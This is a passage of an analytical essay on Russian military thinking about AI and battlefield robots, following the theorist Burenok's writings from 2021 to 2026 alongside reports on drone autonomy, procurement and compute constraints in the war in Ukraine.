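Two other groups wrote about the same subject, but there is no good evidence that they took it from Burenok. O. V. Maslennikov and colleagues published an article on "intellectualisation" in *Military Thought* in July 2020, nine months before Burenok's, so Burenok did not introduce the word there. Nadibaidze cites the group's 2021 article on people and military AI for the view that AI can assist operators and lighten their mental load, and does not connect it with Burenok. Puranen and Kukkola cite Durnev and colleagues, for their 2023 article on AI risks, among Russian writers who expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop and who reject "terminator" androids. Durnev co-wrote the 2018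 article, so his later work would not show that the idea had spread beyond its first authors anyway.

Burenok's standing abroad is higher than these citations suggest. Puranen and Kukkola call him the leading Russian theorist of military AI, but they do not measure his influence on other Russian writers. They also find that Russians do not yet commonly use the term "intellectualisation of warfare", although Russian views on command resemble Chinese ones. In China, the army and the Communist Party leadership define the official terms for forms of warfare, and the 2019 military strategy envisaged a shift towards "intelligentised" war. Russian terminology is more varied and contested, which probably makes it harder for any one theorist's phrase to become standard.

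### AI as a trained machine

Buravlev and Vetoshkin hold that AI cannot replace or surpass human intellect. They treat human intellect and reason (*razum*) as the same thing, and say that AI lacks self-awareness, creative insight, a soul and the ability to set its own goals. They see AI as a machine that people have taught to perform some human functions. If they are right, a "reasoning weapon" is a contradiction in terms, though they do not draw that conclusion or argue with Burenok.

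Buravlev and Vetoshkin mainly argue that AI cannot exceed human intellect because it derives from it. This does not follow. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and became far stronger than any human player, including its makers. Buravlev and Vetoshkin themselves accept that AI can outperform an average person in a particular field. A weapon also does not need a soul to be faster and more accurate than a soldier. Its lack of a conscience is a better reason for not letting it decide whom to kill.

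They are nevertheless as keen on military AI as Burenok. They call it necessary where people's lives are at risk, and consider falling behind in it the greatest threat to national security. Their first tasks include working out tactics for "intellectual" weapons, deciding what these weapons should look like over the next five to ten years, and checking whether Russian industry can make them. They also suggest using tests like those in education to measure how far people can trust an AI system, which is at least a start on the practical safeguards that Burenok asked for but did not describe.

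Gnatik is more worried that people will drop out of decisions, and sees this as the main threat, because neural networks are too opaque for an operator to check and fast weapons leave too little time to try. Burenok nevertheless went on to propose robots in 2025 as the main answer to the army's ineffective weapons. Gnatik also quotes a warning by three other Russian authors that opposing sides' AI systems may interact in unforeseen ways, and that deterrence may fail as a result. Burenok's eight problems do not include this risk, which could arise even if each side's system was lawful, secure and working as its designers intended.

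## From intelligent weapons to battlefield robots, 2024 to 2026

In 2021 Burenok was writing mostly about machines that did not exist yet. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he drew lessons from the war in three articles in *Armament and Economics*. He did not use the phrase *razumnoe oruzhie* in any of them or call for weapons that learn, although learning was part of his 2021 definition of AI. He now wanted robots in large numbers and software to help direct them.

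### Lessons from open sources

In *On the Prospects for the Weapons, Military and Special Equipment Development*, Burenok (2024) wrote that the war had proved many forecasts about weapons and warfare wrong, but he did not say whose. He worked from open sources, mostly Russian military news sites, so the article is better evidence of what a Russian planner believed than of what happened at the front.

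He found that armies with more vehicles than ever were advancing more slowly than armies did in the First World War. Infantry did most of the fighting, and heavy equipment only supported it. Constant surveillance made it almost impossible to gather a large force in secret, and mines, anti-tank weapons and attack drones stopped the vehicles that did move. Even a small-calibre gun could put a tank out of action by smashing its radio and sights.

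Russian air defences were poorly suited to drones. In range tests, the radar of the Tor missile system detected small drones only 3 to 4 kilometres away. The Pantsir's radar detected them at 3 to 5 kilometres, which is about the minimum range of its missiles, so a drone is almost too close to shoot down by the time the crew sees it.

Burenok's main conclusion was that forces must strike targets faster. He wanted every unit to know at once what any unit had spotted. The network would then choose a weapon, strike, check the result and report it to every unit. He called for removing people from this process as far as possible, because they slow target assignment so much that a mobile enemy gets away.

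His evidence was the software that Ukraine uses, including Palantir's data analysis and Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and scouts. But by his own description these programs give people information and recommendations, so they show that an army gains from faster information, not that it gains from strikes without human approval.

The article also describes how neither side can reliably tell its own drones from the enemy's. This is a serious obstacle to automatic strikes, though Burenok did not make the connection. Equipment that identifies friendly aircraft would fit on many drones, but it is highly secret, and the enemy would inevitably capture some. Burenok thought that losing drones to friendly fire might do less harm than losing the secret. He saw the same problem on the ground, even in identifying individual soldiers in a town. Without a solution,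 an automatic system would shoot at its own side faster than people can.

### The case for robots

Burenok was harsher a year later. In *Battlefield Robotization*, Burenok (2025) wrote that planners had been "absolutely wrong" about the role of crewed machines on the battlefield, though he exempted Russia's strategic forces from this criticism. He argued that tanks could no longer lead an assault because missiles or drones could destroy any that came forward to fire directly. They had become armoured artillery, firing from cover at targets their crews could not see. The cages that crews welded on for protection made the tanks' weapons less effective. Crewed aircraft, he added, had almost stopped appearing over the front.

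Ordinary vehicles could bring supplies no closer than 20 to 40 kilometres from the line of contact. Closer in, drones and ground robots were carrying more and more of the supplies. Soldiers had to carry the wounded out by hand, which often took so long that the wounded died of injuries they might have survived.

ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026) broadly supports Burenok's supply figure. It describes an expanding zone 15 to 25 kilometres from the front where drones put any person or vehicle at elevated risk. Burenok's upper figure is higher, but he was describing where ordinary transport can work, and a loaded truck is a valuable enough target to justify using a long-range drone.

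Burenok also wrote that the cycle from reconnaissance to strike had shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now played a "negative role" by slowing it down. Other Russian strategists have similar hopes for technology. In *A new face of war*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Jonsson (2026) finds that they see AI, drones and better networks as a way to break the deadlock at the front and make manoeuvre possible again.

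But the deadlock has other causes. SCEEUS's *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026) points out that neither side has been able to build up the reserves for a decisive victory, and that both have paid more attention to technical remedies. If so, robots would help mainly by doing the work of missing soldiers, and faster strikes alone would not get the front moving.

Burenok expected assault detachments of remotely controlled robots to appear at the front in the near future, perhaps including robot dogs armed with rifles, grenade launchers or machine guns. The Russian and Ukrainian armies had already tried similar attacks. Russian troops sent small tracked robots with grenade launchers into an attack near Berdychi in March 2024, and Ukrainian drones destroyed some of them. That December, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked near Lyptsi with ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. People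 steered the machines in both attacks. Using robots spares the crew, but a robot crossing open ground is about as exposed as a tank. Burenok recognized this problem. He noted that Russia was mostly converting existing tanks and infantry carriers into robots, and he wanted new designs that are harder to see and hit.

### A control system built on scenarios

Robots that differ in purpose and design need someone or something to coordinate them. Burenok proposed group employment, which means using several robotic complexes as one coordinated group. One robot might scout while another jams radios and a third carries ammunition, and if the enemy destroys one, another can take over its task. He expected such a group to achieve much more than the same robots working separately.

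But he admitted that nobody has yet used these systems in groups for real combat tasks in unpredictable conditions. Researchers have not even formalised how such a group would fight or where its extra strength would come from. This is the most important admission in the article, because most of his programme depends on solving that problem.

The proposed solution is a group control system that plans the robots' actions automatically. It starts from a store of scenarios, each a set of combat episodes that together accomplish a task. Suppose the task is to get ammunition to a platoon across two kilometres of open field (the example is not Burenok's). The system compares this task with its stored scenarios and picks the closest, say a night supply run with a scout drone in front. It then simulates the run with the actual terrain, robots and enemy positions, and estimates how well it would go.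 If the simulated carrier keeps getting hit at a road crossing, the system tries another route or adds a decoy, and simulates again. After many rounds, it chooses the plan with the best simulated result.

Each scenario goes through five stages:

1. Military specialists develop it.
2. They formalise it so that a computer can work with it.
3. They simulate it with a group of virtual robots.
4. They test it with real robots on ranges, in exercises and in training.
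5. Units work through it while performing combat and support tasks.

This is closer to automation than to AI by Burenok's 2021 standard, because people write the scenarios in advance and he does not say that the system would learn from a failed run. The approach also fits badly with his argument that similar situations do not recur in combat. The best defence of it is that small episodes recur more than whole battles do. Supply runs differ, but most involve a load, a route and someone trying to stop them. Simulation can then adapt the stored plan to the details, as long as the model is right. If the model lacks a new jammer that the enemy brought in yesterday, the system will choose a bad plan with high confidence.

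The first of Burenok's research priorities for the near and medium term was to decide which tasks robots should perform. He also wanted research on how to make robots more autonomous, further reduce the operator's role, move from single robots to groups, and use robots alongside conventional weapons. The last priority combined safety, reliability, checks on technical readiness and ease of manufacture.

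### Buying what nobody planned

In 2026 Burenok and colleagues argued that the central supply of army equipment had reacted too slowly to the war, so other channels grew up beside it, such as inventors working on their own initiative, rapid development projects and charities. They added that some of these channels had turned into businesses, and that the sellers did not always compete fairly. SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War* (2025) includes a paper by the analyst Samuel Bendett on the volunteers, who have delivered drones, vehicles and medical equipment, though there are clear limits to what they can do.

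One of their examples shows why a long-term plan cannot cover such products. Ukrainian engineers put a 4G modem and a Russian SIM card in a drone, which no planner would have ordered ten years ahead. Over Russia, the drone connects to the mobile network and corrects its position from tower to tower. This is cheaper than satellite navigation and often more reliable.

Russian procurement rules do not cover commercial products properly, so troops have no legitimate basis for using them. Nobody objects during a war, but Burenok and colleagues feared that in peacetime the gap could abruptly slow the development of new weapons. They proposed changing how the state licenses manufacturers and writing rules for accepting commercial products into service. They also wanted common interfaces for control and communications, and soldiers trained to use the products without revealing secrets or their positions.

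They also wanted to redefine "weapon system" to include modified equipment, commercial parts and civilian technology brought together for a particular operation. They argued that the definition determines funding, because huge sums go to what the armament programme counts as weapons, while civilian products are left to the market.

Their largest proposal was a separate state programme for commercial supplies. It would list what the Defence Ministry needs and how much it can spend, leaving quantities and delivery dates to each contract, because commercial firms would not accept the armament programme's long-term assignments at fixed prices. This is a considerable concession for specialists in programme-target planning, since the ministry would no longer know years ahead what it would receive or when.

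The Molniya drone supports their case. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes how volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and how the state paid for mass production after it worked at the front. The first version reportedly cost about $300. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model, against about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. But the government's habit of tightening control may work against the proposal. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), ISW warned that the Kremlin was doing this to volunteer developers, who could lose the independence that made them useful.

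### Preparing a decision and taking it

*Battlefield Robotization* ends with a call for fewer people on the battlefield and fewer controlling the robots. AI would, as far as possible, take over analysing the situation and preparing decisions. At first sight, this contradicts Burenok's 2021 warning about machines that commit war crimes.

AI can do a lot of staff work without reviving Burenok's worry about who is responsible. For example, a program can prepare a decision by ranking five targets and recommending a weapon for each, while an officer makes the decision to order the strike. The officer can refuse on seeing that one of the targets is an ambulance, and can be held responsible afterwards for failing to check.

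The 2024 article is harder to reconcile with his warnings because he wanted to remove people "as far as possible" from a chain that included the strike itself. That wording leaves room for someone to approve the strike, but he did not say that anyone should. His 2025 wording is more cautious, though he still treats people as a source of delay. If the whole cycle takes seconds, the time an officer needs to read and consider a recommendation is the delay Burenok wanted to cut.

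Recommendations also shape decisions. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* argues that the debate on military AI must consider how decision-support tools change human judgement. An officer who sees only the software's top three options may never think of a fourth, such as waiting.

Burenok argues for removing people on grounds of speed. Russian diplomats made a different argument in July 2022, according to Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023). They said that autonomous weapons do not panic or take revenge, and that more accurate ones could reduce strikes on civilians. This argument at least addresses whom the weapons hit. None of Burenok's three wartime articles mentions humanitarian law, and he does not say whether he thought the eight problems of 2021 had become less serious or belonged in another article.

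### How much autonomy Russia has in use

Most of the autonomy in use is narrow. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who calls it "task-level autonomy", meaning help with tracking, navigation and the final approach. With the Molniya, a typical example, an operator picks the target. If jamming cuts the link, the software keeps the drone on course by following a moving patch of contrast, but it cannot tell a tank from a lorry.

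Automatic target lock can still fail. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In June 2025 ISW judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. Both had turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because nobody can jam them and they don't need AI.

The main exception is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that finds and chooses targets with an on-board neural network. Bondar concludes that it is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the ones they examined in June and July 2025, but no communication equipment in those from October and November, which means nobody can jam or recall them.

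V2Us also fly in groups of six or seven, apparently recognising each other by coloured markings on their wings. Bondar reports that in May 2025 seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. An operator may have been involved in this attack, since V2Us recovered that summer still had modems. The later version has no modem, so an operator could not explain similar behaviour.

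ISW reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of what seems to be the same type, in test groups of two to six. Over a month, that rate would come to 900 to 1,500 drones, more than the reported number of Lancets that September, so the launches may have gone beyond testing.

These reports qualify Burenok's admission about group employment, which he published months after the first of them. A flock of identical drones that avoid each other and attack together is a simple form of group employment, but it is still far from his system, in which different robots divide a task among themselves according to a plan. The closest Russian design was probably a 2021 concept from the company Kronshtadt, in which a large drone would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers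 thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

The network that Burenok wanted in 2024 is also incomplete. ISW found in 2025 that Russia was still trying to catch up with Ukraine's Delta. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated command system. Russia has reportedly begun to introduce Svod, which gives tactical commanders a picture of the battlefield.

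### Chips, specialists and money

In 2023 Zysk listed corruption, unpredictable funding, the emigration of specialists and restricted access to foreign technology as obstacles to Russian military AI, but warned against dismissing Russia's ambitions. The V2U shows that the warning was justified. Despite sanctions, it runs on a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia.

Bondar examined 705 AI-related components that Ukraine had recorded from captured or downed Russian drones. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. The records show that Russia has been able to get foreign electronics, mainly through China. The count covers database entries, so it does not measure how many drones carry each part.

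Russia is much weaker in the computing power needed to train large models. Its national strategy aims to raise domestic capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) by 2030. If the target refers to calculations at the precision usual in AI training, about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips would meet it. American companies have trained models on more than a hundred thousand chips. Russian developers therefore mostly adapt American, European and Chinese models that anyone can download. This matters little for a drone that only has to find vehicles, but it matters more for software that would analyse a whole battle.

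The strategy also calls for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. The government expects to need about a million drone specialists by then, civilian and military, most of them operators and technicians.

Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, May 18–26, 2026* (2026) quotes an assessment that the war is slowing the Russian economy but not causing it to collapse. Russia can probably keep paying for cheap drones, but it is less clear what else it can afford. Burenok and colleagues repeated a warning from Russian commentators that a country trying to develop digital warfare while also rebuilding a mechanised army would probably lack the resources to do either properly.

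Russia seems to be pursuing both large ground forces and advanced technology. Monaghan (2026) finds in *Moscow's views of the war of tomorrow* that Russia is re-creating large ground formations and modernising its nuclear forces, while its formal doctrine has not changed and its adaptations to the war remain tactical. In June 2025 Putin ordered that the new armament programme focus on advanced technologies, AI above all, and include robots for land and sea. The programme is classified, so outsiders don't know how it divides money between robots and tanks.
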